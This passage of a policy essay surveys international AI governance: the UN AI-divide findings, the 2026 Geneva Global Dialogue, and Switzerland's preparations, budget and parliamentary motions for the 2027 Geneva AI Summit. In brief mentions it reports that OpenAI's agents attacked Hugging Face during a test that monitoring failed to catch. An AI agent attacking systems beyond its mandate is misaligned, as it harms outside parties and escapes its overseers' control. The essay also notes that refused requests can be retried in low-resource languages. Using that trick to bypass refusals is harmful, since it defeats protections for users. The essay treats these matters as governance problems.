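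The panel also found that few countries shape the technology. In 2025, American institutions produced 59 notable AI models, Chinese institutions produced 35, and the rest of the world produced 13. Companies produced 91% of these models. The report cites a UN estimate that 118 countries, mostly in the global South, take no part in the major discussions on governing AI. Even in advanced economies, most governments lack the technical staff to keep up.

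The panel describes the AI divide as a gap in the capacity to influence how AI develops, which is broader than the usual idea of a gap between those who can use AI and those who cannot. A health ministry in a poor country may be able to rent a leading model over the internet, but it probably cannot inspect the model, test it thoroughly in local languages or stop the supplier from withdrawing it. The report gives an example in Tigrinya, which 7 to 9 million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia. Machine translation rendered "antibiotics" as "insecticides", so patients were told they had received insecticides intravenously. Cheaper access would not prevent that mistake, but local testing might.

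The divide can also make models easier to misuse. The United Nations panel reports that models produce unsafe answers more readily in languages with little training data than in English. If a model refuses a request in English, someone could exploit this by repeating the request in one of those languages.

Open-weight models create a harder conflict between preventing misuse and reducing dependence on foreign companies. A country can adapt these models to its own needs and keep sensitive data at home, and no foreign company can switch them off. But users can also remove the safeguards without the developer noticing. A rule against publishing the most dangerous models would reduce misuse, but it could also take away one of the cheapest ways for countries to become less dependent. A high capability threshold would reduce this conflict by exempting most open models, at least until they became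 dangerous too.

The panel's case for the UN is less convincing. It calls a UN-based platform for talks between developers, states and scientists "one promising option", but it assumes that the UN is the leading global forum for risks on this scale. It also concedes that there is little evidence on whether existing rules and voluntary codes work.

### The July meeting in Geneva

Delegations from 163 countries and more than 60 ministers attended the first Global Dialogue on 6 and 7 July, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The UN's technology envoy had spoken of more than 170 countries at the opening, but the lower number, from the co-chairs' later summary, is probably more reliable.

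The United Nations' *Setting the Scene*, an automatic transcript of the opening, records four priorities from António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General:

- On safety, he wanted common baselines for frontier systems and common ways to evaluate and verify risks. He also proposed a pledge under which companies would test AI for child safety before children could use it, block sexual images of children and connect a child in distress to a person.
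- On human rights, he wanted people to make and answer for high-stakes decisions in justice, healthcare and policing.
- On capacity, he promised recommendations for a Global Fund for AI to pay for skills, data and affordable computing power. He said private investment in AI infrastructure had approached half a trillion dollars in a year, and called public investment in developing countries' AI capacity "a rounding error" by comparison.
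- On transparency, he asked companies to publish their carbon, water and land use and to run every data centre on renewable power by 2030.

The common baselines were the closest he came to proposing a limit on frontier models, and he gave no threshold or deadline for them. He also repeated his call for a ban on autonomous weapons, although the Dialogue covers only civilian AI.

The co-chairs, both ambassadors to the UN, had modest aims. Egriselda López of El Salvador said that taking part requires skills, infrastructure and financing as well as a place in the room. Rein Tammsaar of Estonia wanted countries to understand their differences and find areas of agreement. But he also hoped for a "San Francisco moment for AI", apparently a reference to the 1945 conference that founded the UN.

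Some governments wanted firmer rules. Luxembourg's prime minister, Luc Frieden, said states must be ready to adopt binding international rules where voluntary principles fall short, and gave military AI as an example. Estonia's president called for cooperation among democratic partners, an approach that suits a smaller group of countries better than a universal one.

The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists four areas of "emerging convergence" from the co-chairs' summary. The first is that AI holds great promise if countries weigh its opportunities against its risks. The second is that gaps in computing power, data and skills determine which countries can develop and govern it. The third is that developers and governments must protect human rights, especially children's, throughout a system's life. The fourth is that no government, company or institution can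 govern AI alone, and that the UN offers a place for them to work together.

Almost any government could accept these points, because none of them restricts what developers may build. They also set no budget or date for closing the gaps, although the South Centre's *SC Statement to 1st Global Dialogue on AI Governance, July 2026* (2026) had asked for financing and measurable progress on behalf of the global South. The next meeting is in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, with co-chairs from Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea.

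### Why many developing countries put exclusion first

Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, the main alliance of developing countries at the UN, described AI as "first and foremost a development issue". Libya's head of state, Mohamed Menfi, said that Africa had 1.4 billion people but fewer than 2% of the world's data centres. Africa has about 17% of the world's population, so its share of data centres would have to grow more than eightfold to match. Saudi Arabia's technology minister asked whether the UN accepted a future in which two countries held 90% of the computing power, a figure that agrees with the panel's.

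Other speakers in the United Nations transcript combined similar demands with requests about safety:

| Speaker | On inclusion | On safety and limits |
|---|---|---|
| Eswatini | Local innovation, computing access and research capacity | Enforceable national and international rules; AI must stay under human authority |
| Lesotho | Skills, open-source software and well-organised public data | Human oversight where AI affects basic rights or public services |
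| El Salvador | A national model of governance suited to its own needs | Responsible governance, without slowing technological progress |
| Kazakhstan | Large computing centres and AI education | Compatible national approaches to safety and accountability |
| Zambia, for a group of states that supports AI capacity building | An equal right for all countries to develop and use AI | Shared risk assessment tools and safety test data |

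One reason for this order of priorities is that these countries can already measure the benefits they miss through exclusion, while the size of the risk from a future frontier model is uncertain. The panel describes one such benefit, a programme in India that used AI to screen over 600,000 people for an eye disease caused by diabetes. It saved thousands of them from preventable blindness, because clinics were ready to treat the people it identified.

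Developing countries also have little power over the risk of losing control of AI. They cannot make OpenAI delay a training run, but they can press richer states for money, technical training and computing power. So even a government that feared loss of control more than exclusion might use its three-minute speech to ask for a fund.

Many of these countries also suspect that limits would keep them behind. The group Zambia spoke for, which China helped to found, strongly urged states not to apply unilateral economic measures that breach international law. It was probably referring to sanctions and export controls, such as those on American chips. The wording suits China, but smaller countries have their own reasons to dislike a system in which the United States can decide who may buy computing power.

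These speeches are imperfect evidence of what governments fear most. The organisers had titled the session "Harnessing the Benefits of AI for All", which invited speakers to talk about benefits. The meeting also ended nine days before Hugging Face disclosed the attack. Developing countries also do not share a single position. Eswatini's prime minister said that voluntary principles "are not enough" and that AI systems must not determine their own growth path outside human authority. Neither the United States nor China has accepted an international rule that strict.

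Countries that give AI risks a low priority can still be highly exposed to them. The United Nations panel considers the global South disproportionately vulnerable to misuse of AI because countries there have fewer means of limiting the damage and recovering. The demands for inclusion and safety also overlap, since staff who can test a model for dangerous mistranslations have some of the skills needed to test it for other dangers. Rich countries that want wide support for limits could therefore offer to pay for national testing institutes, which would be useful even if no treaty followed.

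### China's proposed organisation and the Security Council

China has offered developing countries another possible forum. In July 2025 its premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which Beijing suggested basing in Shanghai. Xi Jinping promoted it to Asia-Pacific leaders that autumn, when it still had no founding treaty. Such a body could appeal to countries that want training, computing power or open-weight models more than limits on AI. But without the United States it would have no authority over most frontier developers. Its members might also come to depend on Chinese companies instead of American ones.

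On 23 September 2026, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, briefed the UN Security Council on the risks of AI, the Associated Press reported. Unlike the General Assembly, the Council can impose duties on every UN member, and with only 15 members it seems able to act quickly. However, the United States and China are among the five permanent members that can veto its decisions, so it cannot impose a limit that either of them firmly opposes.

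The Council would be more useful for extending a rule that Washington and Beijing had already accepted. It did something similar in 2004, when resolution 1540 required all states to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from terrorists and other non-state actors. A resolution on the most dangerous AI models could follow that example, since Scott Bessent says he wants to keep such models from the same groups. The 178 UN members outside the Council would then have to obey a rule they had no vote on.

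## Switzerland and the Geneva AI Summit of 2027

The AI summits are even less formal than the UN Dialogue. They have no charter, permanent secretariat or fixed membership. The host decides whom to invite, which gives it unusual influence over what governments discuss. Switzerland, which has about nine million people and no frontier AI developer, will host the summit in June 2027.

### From Bletchley to New Delhi

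| Summit | Emphasis | Main result | Who stayed out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Extreme risk | 28 countries and the EU acknowledged that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm, and agreed to study the risks together | None of the governments present; the United States and China both signed |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Safety and innovation | 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks; 27 countries and the EU agreed to work on shared risk thresholds | China attended but did not sign the ministers' statement |
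| Paris, February 2025 | Economic and social benefits | About 60 signatories, including China, supported "inclusive and sustainable" AI | The United States and Britain |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Development and inclusion | More than 80 countries endorsed a declaration on sharing the benefits of AI through voluntary cooperation | Neither of the two leading AI powers; the United States and China both endorsed it |

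*Austragung eines KI-Gipfels in der Schweiz* (2026), a collection of draft papers from UVEK, the Swiss ministry in charge of the Geneva summit, describes how the summits have changed. The British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, called the first one an "AI Safety Summit". By Paris it had become an "AI Action Summit", where France presented itself as a technology centre and governments outbid one another with investment pledges worth hundreds of billions. Digital Watch's *Geneva 2027 Summit and Switzerland’s vision for AI* similarly observes that each summit reflected its host's character.

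The number of signatories is a poor guide to a summit's ambition. Britain refused to sign in Paris partly because it thought the text was too vague on global governance and too weak on national security. The US vice president, JD Vance, promised in his speech there that his government would defend American leadership in AI. A year later the United States endorsed the New Delhi declaration, which required very little of it.

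The Seoul summit attracted the least attention but produced the most specific promises. The companies said they would not develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its severe risks below certain thresholds. However, they set those thresholds themselves, and no one could enforce the promise.

The summits had therefore largely moved on from extreme risk before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. Geneva will be the first summit since the attack.

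### How Switzerland won the summit

There is no formal procedure for choosing a summit host. The previous, current and next hosts consult one another, and the current one has the most say. Albert Rösti, the minister responsible for communications on Switzerland's seven-member Federal Council, proposed a Geneva summit while in Paris in 2025 (Swissinfo's *Swiss government minister proposes AI summit in Switzerland*). He wanted to hold it in 2026, but India took that year. In June 2025, the Federal Council announced that it wanted to host in 2027 (Swiss Federal Council's *Switzerland to host a global summit on artificial intelligence in 2027* (2025)).

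Other countries also wanted to host the summit, so Swiss officials sought India's support. They co-chaired one of its preparatory working groups and budgeted 50,000 francs for an exhibition stand in New Delhi. On 20 February 2026 the Swiss ambassador Thomas Schneider told delegates there that his country was proud to be the next host (Schneider (2026), in *From New Delhi to Geneva*).

The draft papers list five aims for the summit. Switzerland would showcase its AI research and business, act as a bridge between rival powers, strengthen Geneva as a centre of diplomacy, promote AI that respects international law, and encourage Swiss companies to use the technology. The third aim was somewhat urgent. UVEK warned that UN headquarters was trying to move digital policy to New York, that Gulf and European cities were competing for international organisations, and that American policy was shrinking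 the ones in Geneva.

The ministry did not mention extreme risk in any of the five aims, which it wrote in 2025, when the evidence for loss of control came mostly from laboratories. This omission helps explain why some members of parliament later thought the government was not ambitious enough.

### The plan for June

The summit will take place at Palexpo, an exhibition centre in Geneva, under the motto "Bridging Innovation and Trust". *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), a page from the Federal Office of Communications (OFCOM), lists two priorities: using AI to bring prosperity and progress for all, and making its use safe, responsible and trustworthy. Neither refers specifically to frontier models, though OFCOM says the framework is open enough to accommodate new developments.

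In August the Federal Council appointed Fabiola Gianotti as its delegate for the summit. She is an Italian physicist who ran CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, from 2016 to 2025. Her job is to shape the summit's scientific and international direction, bring in important participants and encourage initiatives that could come out of it. She can't commit other governments to anything, but at CERN she worked with many governments that shared the laboratory's costs and disagreed about them.

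Preparatory events called "Road to Geneva" are open to companies, researchers and campaigners. Digital Watch's *Report on Geneva 2027 AI Summit preparations available* describes an earlier consultation, which collected views at a roundtable in April and through an open call. Under the drafts, about five working groups would also prepare declarations or agreements in advance. This matters because ministers meeting for two days have little time to write them.

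The government plans to spend about six million francs. By UVEK's figures, Britain spent about 43 million francs on Bletchley and France about 11 million on Paris. A draft budget from December 2025, which came to 5.4 million with a reserve, gives an idea of where the money would go:

| Item | Francs |
|---|---|
| Hire of Palexpo and its services | 1,000,000 |
| Security, including 200,000 for cybersecurity | 600,000 |
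| Event agency | 500,000 |
| Lunches and coffee for about 2,200 people | 375,000 |
| Preparatory meetings of the working groups | 85,000 |

The catering would cost more than four times as much as the working groups' meetings. The meeting figure excludes the main cost of preparing an agreement, the negotiators' time, which the departments pay for from existing budgets. Because the Federal Council decided that the summit must not require additional general federal funds, the departments have to take those people from other work.

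Sponsors cover part of the summit's cost, and by December 2025 cantons, companies, foundations and universities had promised 2.5 million francs. A sponsor that gives at least 250,000 francs gets a place on a panel in the official programme and two seats at a dinner for important guests. Sponsors must have a sufficient connection to Switzerland, and sponsorship gives them no vote on a declaration. Still, the government is selling speaking time at a meeting about how to govern some of the potential sponsors, and it would be sensible to publish how much each sponsor paid.

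### Ministers instead of presidents

Switzerland will mainly invite the ministers responsible for AI. According to cash.ch's *Schweiz setzt auf minimale internationale KI-Regulierung*, Rösti said in July that the exceptions would be the leaders of previous host countries and of Switzerland's neighbours. He says inviting ministers will make the discussions more concrete. Money was also a reason, since UVEK expected a meeting of heads of state and government to cost several million francs more, largely for security.

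Neither the United States nor China belongs to either group, so under that plan Trump and Xi would not be invited, while the leaders of Austria and South Korea would. Blick's *Riesen-Gipfel in Genf* remarks that the Swiss government is not being lavish with an event it regards as a diplomatic coup.

A ministerial summit could still include the most important people, since Scott Bessent and He Lifeng, who lead the talks between Washington and Beijing, are a Treasury secretary and a vice premier. The Seoul summit also suggests that such a meeting can produce specific promises without much publicity. The format would be a weakness if the two governments sent junior officials, who would have to check every difficult sentence with their capitals.

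### Rösti's case for minimal rules

After the UN Dialogue in July, Rösti told reporters that it was up to the UN to present minimal rules for AI, and that the industry should set up a system to certify companies for good practice. cash.ch quotes him as asking for minimal "regulation", but Swissinfo's *Bundesrat Rösti fordert minimale globale KI-Regeln* uses the word "governance", which could consist entirely of voluntary commitments. In September he said that Switzerland favoured regulation as long as it was light enough not to hinder innovation (cash.ch's *Rösti möchte KI-Gipfel als Rahmen für Debatte in der Schweiz*).

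In July he said he would regret it if the risks of AI were the main subject by the end of the summit. In September he said its most important goal was to show that Switzerland offers "the best basis for investing in AI projects", as quoted in Netzwoche's *Bundesrat Albert Rösti und Digitalswitzerland machen die Schweiz fit für den KI-Gipfel* (2026).

There is a realistic argument for Rösti's caution. He said that the United States would not wait for Switzerland and then follow its recommendations. Trump has rejected "globalist regulation", so the United States would probably refuse to sign a demanding text, as it did with the much milder one in Paris.

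Certification is also practical because it needs no treaty and Geneva already houses several international standards bodies. It could help a hospital choose a reliable supplier. But certifying a company is different from testing a model. An assessor with a checklist might have approved OpenAI's monitoring before the July attack, because the company had both an alarm and staff on call. To catch such a failure, a certifier would have to examine how people respond to real alerts, which requires access similar to that of embedded evaluators.

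Companies also need a reason to seek the certificate. Suppliers want one because customers ask for it, but no customer is involved when a developer tests an unreleased model. Company certification therefore works much better for everyday products than for extreme risks. Baptiste Hurni, a Social Democrat in the Council of States, the upper chamber, objected to Rösti's approach in a newspaper column headlined "Minimal regulation, maximum danger" (Hurni (2026), in *IA*).

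### The motions in parliament

On 2 October 2026, members of all six parliamentary groups in the National Council, the lower chamber, jointly demanded a more ambitious summit. They said that being a good host was not enough, and asked for more resources and an explicit goal (Swissinfo's *Schweiz soll Risiken bei KI-Gipfel 2027 in Genf ins Zentrum stellen*). They wanted verifiable results rather than non-binding declarations of intent (Swissinfo's *La Suisse doit placer les risques au coeur du sommet sur l'IA*). Gerhard Andrey, a Green, warned against underestimating the situation. Isabelle Chappuis of the Centre party pointed to automated cyberattacks and autonomous weapons.

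Schurter (2026), in *Bundesrat Rösti will schwache KI-Regulierung*, described this as growing political pressure on Rösti. Some of it came from members of his own Swiss People's Party, whose group is one of the six. Each group had some members in support, but not necessarily a majority.

The motions would instruct the Federal Council to do three things:

- work actively at the summit towards internationally coordinated minimum standards for the extreme risks of the most capable models, based on their capabilities and effects;
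- support the further development of an international network that ensures shared safety standards, independent evaluation and verification;
- strengthen Swiss initiatives for technical infrastructure.

The first point leaves out training compute, so it could cover a distilled or modified model. The second probably refers to the network of government testing institutes that grew out of the Seoul summit.

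Linda de Ventura, a Social Democrat, filed a separate motion, with 14 co-signatories, asking the government to use the summit to begin work on a treaty. On 13 November, Inside IT's *Bundesrat lehnt ersten Vorstoss zum KI-Gipfel ab* (2026) reported that the Federal Council opposed the motion but shared part of the concern. On 19 November, according to cash.ch, the Federal Council published an opinion saying it was ready to accept the cross-party motions.

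| | Cross-party motions | De Ventura's motion |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Coordinated minimum standards for extreme risks | An international process towards an agreement on serious risks, as ambitious as possible |
| Legal form | Open | Binding under international law |
| Sponsors | Members of all six groups | De Ventura and 14 co-signatories |
| Federal Council | Accepts | Rejects |

The legal form is the most likely explanation for the government's two answers, though it gave no reasons for accepting the cross-party motions. States can agree on a minimum standard without making it law. The motions also require the government only to work towards the standards, so it could comply fully without obtaining any.

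Rösti can also accept them without abandoning his position. "Minimal" regulation means few rules, while a "minimum" standard is one that everyone must meet, and it can be strict. A single rule barring developers from training a model above a certain capability without outside testers in the building would be short but very demanding. The sponsors and the minister can therefore support the same sentence and expect different things from it. In a column for Inside IT on 25 November, Andrey wrote that the government had "got an appetite" after some hesitation and was now speaking more ambitiously about the summit. As a sponsor, he has an interest in believing that its attitude has changed, and officials' speeches are weaker evidence than a negotiating text would be.

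The Federal Council's opinion is only a recommendation. The National Council votes first, and a motion binds the government only if the Council of States passes it too. No National Council vote had been reported by early December, but one may still have taken place, because the chamber can approve uncontested motions without debate and such decisions get little coverage.

If the National Council approved the motions in December, the Council of States probably could not vote until the spring session in March, about three months before the summit. The government can act on the motions before then because it has already accepted their content. De Ventura's motion could also still pass, because parliament can adopt a motion against the government's advice. But diplomats would need months to prepare a treaty process, and they have not yet been instructed to do so.

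A new parliamentary group on AI, with nearly 30 members from both chambers, planned to begin work in the winter session. According to ICTjournal's *Un nouveau groupe parlementaire veut renforcer la place suisse de l'IA* (2026), the group aims for good conditions for innovation and responsible use. These aims are closer to Rösti's priorities than to the motions.

### Swiss AI law and the Council of Europe convention

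Switzerland has no general AI law. Existing laws, such as the data protection law, apply to AI as they do to other technology. Swiss companies that sell AI systems in the EU must also follow the EU's AI Act.

In February 2025 the Federal Council decided to ratify the Council of Europe's convention on AI, change Swiss law where the convention required it, and otherwise prefer sector-specific rules and voluntary measures. *Copyright in the Age of AI*, a bulletin from the law firm Homburger, explains that the aim was to use AI's potential for the Swiss economy. The justice department was due to present a draft law for consultation by the end of 2026. The government has used that draft as a reason to wait. datenrecht.ch reports that the Federal Council cited it in May 2025, when the National Council debated and rejected a motion on deepfakes. In July 2026 Switzerland stayed out of a new coalition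 of 17 states on protecting children from AI, and Rösti said the country should first wait for a separate bill on online platforms.

Parliament can be stricter when a domestic industry is at stake. Homburger warns that a proposal to strengthen copyright against AI developers would be exceptionally restrictive by international standards, though the firm advises businesses and may exaggerate the danger.

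The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 states and is separate from the EU. Its convention is the first legally binding international treaty on AI, and countries outside Europe can join. Schneider, the Swiss ambassador who spoke in New Delhi, chaired the committee that negotiated it. Switzerland signed in March 2025, but a state is fully bound only once it ratifies. If the Swiss parliament approves the necessary legal changes, opponents can force a popular vote by collecting 50,000 signatures within 100 days.

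The treaty requires its parties to ensure that AI systems are consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must assess risks, make oversight possible and give people a way to complain about decisions that seriously affect them. The rules cover public authorities and companies acting for them. For other companies, each country may apply the treaty's duties or address the risks another way.

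The convention does little about extreme risk. It has no threshold for frontier models and no inspectors. It leaves out national defence, and a country need not apply it to activities that protect its national security. It also exempts research on systems that are not yet available for use, unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. It is debatable whether OpenAI's July test met that condition, but the convention would not have bound OpenAI anyway, because the United States has signed but not ratified it.

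Even so, the convention offers lessons for anyone who wants de Ventura's treaty. Negotiators took about two years to write it, and they got the United States to sign partly by letting governments choose how to handle private companies. A treaty on frontier models could not include the same concession, because private companies build almost all of them.

### Spiez, Basel and CERN

Andrey argues in his Inside IT column that Switzerland already has a model for each part of the problem. He wants the National Test Institute for Cybersecurity (NTC) to become for AI what the Spiez laboratory is for chemical and biological agents. He also wants Geneva to become for AI what Basel is for banks, and a decentralised "AI CERN" to do the research.

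The Spiez laboratory is a Swiss government institute that identifies chemical, biological and radioactive substances. It is on the list of laboratories that the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) trusts to analyse samples from suspected attacks. The OPCW sends parts of the same sample to at least two laboratories, and each must pass regular accuracy tests to stay on the list. A small neutral country can evidently do this work well, and governments take the findings seriously.

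The NTC looks for security flaws in software and devices, so it has some relevant skills. But Spiez can rely on a treaty that requires states to admit inspectors and let them take samples. An AI institute in Switzerland would have to ask OpenAI or a Chinese developer for access, and they could refuse. The science of testing AI models is also less settled than that of detecting nerve agents, where two good laboratories should agree on what a sample contains. Two good teams may disagree about what a model can do because one made more attempts or wrote better instructions, so the OPCW's practice of giving the same sample to several laboratories would be worth copying.

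The Basel Committee is the best comparison for the minimum standards in the motions. Central bank governors from the main Western economies and Japan set it up in 1974, after a failed German bank caused losses abroad. Its rules have no legal force, but members promise to put them into national law, and the committee publishes reviews of how well they have done so. In 1988 it agreed that large international banks must hold capital, meaning money from owners that can absorb losses, equal to at least 8% of their assets after adjusting for risk.

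A similar committee for AI could be small, avoid the delays of a treaty and still produce binding national rules. The Basel rules also spread well beyond the committee's members. But AI differs from banking in two ways. Basel's members were supervisors who already had power over their banks, while the US government still relies mostly on voluntary commitments from frontier developers. Regulators can also calculate a capital ratio from a bank's accounts, but no comparable number exists for the danger of a model.

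The 1988 Basel capital rules grew out of a 1987 agreement between the United States and Britain. Other countries had good reason to join because their banks wanted to do business in New York and London. Basel provided the venue, but the pressure came from the countries with the biggest financial markets. For any similar agreement on frontier AI at Geneva, that pressure would come mainly from Washington and Beijing. Even when banks follow capital rules, they can still fail. Credit Suisse, one of Switzerland's two largest banks, met its capital requirements until days before its rescue in 2023.

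Twelve European states founded CERN in 1954 as a joint laboratory for physics that none of them could easily afford alone. Member states pay according to their income, and researchers publish their results. The organisation does no military work and does not regulate anyone.

Andrey suggests that Switzerland contribute its open-source language model, Apertus, and the Alps supercomputer in Ticino. Both are serious assets for research, but they are well below the frontier. The largest version of Apertus has 70 billion parameters and learned from about 15 trillion tokens. By the usual formula, its training took

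C ≈ 6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²⁴

operations. That is about two-thirds of the EU's threshold and a sixteenth of California's. CERN's own budget is a little over a billion francs a year, a tiny fraction of the half trillion dollars that António Guterres says private investors put into AI infrastructure in a year.

A joint laboratory would therefore do more to narrow the AI divide and advance safety research than to compete with frontier developers. It might, for example, give scientists from smaller countries the computing power and staff to test open models in their own languages. If governments did raise enough money to build a frontier model, they would add another competitor to the race. The laboratory would also need an exception to CERN's rule of publishing everything, because it could not safely share a model that helps people make weapons.

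Of the three, Basel comes closest to what the motions ask for, and Spiez shows what independent testing could look like once governments have guaranteed access. CERN is the loosest comparison, though it may appeal most to countries that want computing power more than rules.

### What a host without frontier developers can do

Switzerland cannot order a developer to test a model, and its threats would not sway Washington or Beijing. Rösti believes the country has considerable influence with companies and researchers. That is plausible for researchers, since Zurich and Lausanne have leading technical universities and several AI companies employ scientists in Zurich. But the Swiss government has made attracting AI companies a main purpose of the summit, which gives it less reason to confront them.

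A host controls the agenda and the first drafts. It can also divide the outcome into several texts, as Seoul did with a leaders' declaration, a ministers' statement and company commitments. If Geneva produced only one declaration, the most reluctant government would determine how strong it was. With several, the United States could sign a short statement on incidents while other states agreed on firmer standards, and each developer would have to decide publicly whether to join a further commitment. The firmer texts would not cover most frontier developers at first, but they could still serve as models for later laws. California, for example, now requires large developers to publish and follow a safety plan, which companies had promised voluntarily in Seoul.

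Some useful results would not require anyone to slow AI development. The American and Chinese governments have agreed to warn each other about incidents but have not published a definition of an incident. A working group could propose a definition, a deadline and a standard report before June. Another could write common terms for embedded evaluators, since OpenAI's and Anthropic's programmes differ on basic matters such as whether evaluators may talk to staff.

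Switzerland could also host the neutral data centre that Harack and colleagues propose for inspections, which would have to be somewhere that both Washington and Beijing accept. Swiss neutrality would help, though each government might still distrust a data centre full of the other country's chips.

If the United States and China are in a prisoner's dilemma, Switzerland can change very little by being a good host. If they are in a stag hunt, each needs assurance that the other will hold back, and a country with no competitor in the race is well placed to help provide it. Diplo, the Geneva organisation behind Digital Watch, wants Switzerland to rely mainly on existing frameworks for trade, human rights, intellectual property and security instead of inventing new rules. Those frameworks would be enough for many everyday uses of AI, but none of them gives an outsider the right to inspect an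 unreleased model.

The Swiss record in the weapons talks suggests that a host's influence is limited. The conference that Julien Thöni chaired in November gave the experts a stronger mandate, but he could not make any state accept a binding treaty. The Geneva AI summit has a further disadvantage, because Switzerland's role as host ends after two days and the next host may prefer another subject. Any network or working group that the Swiss want to last will need a budget, a secretariat and a date for its next meeting before the ministers leave Palexpo.
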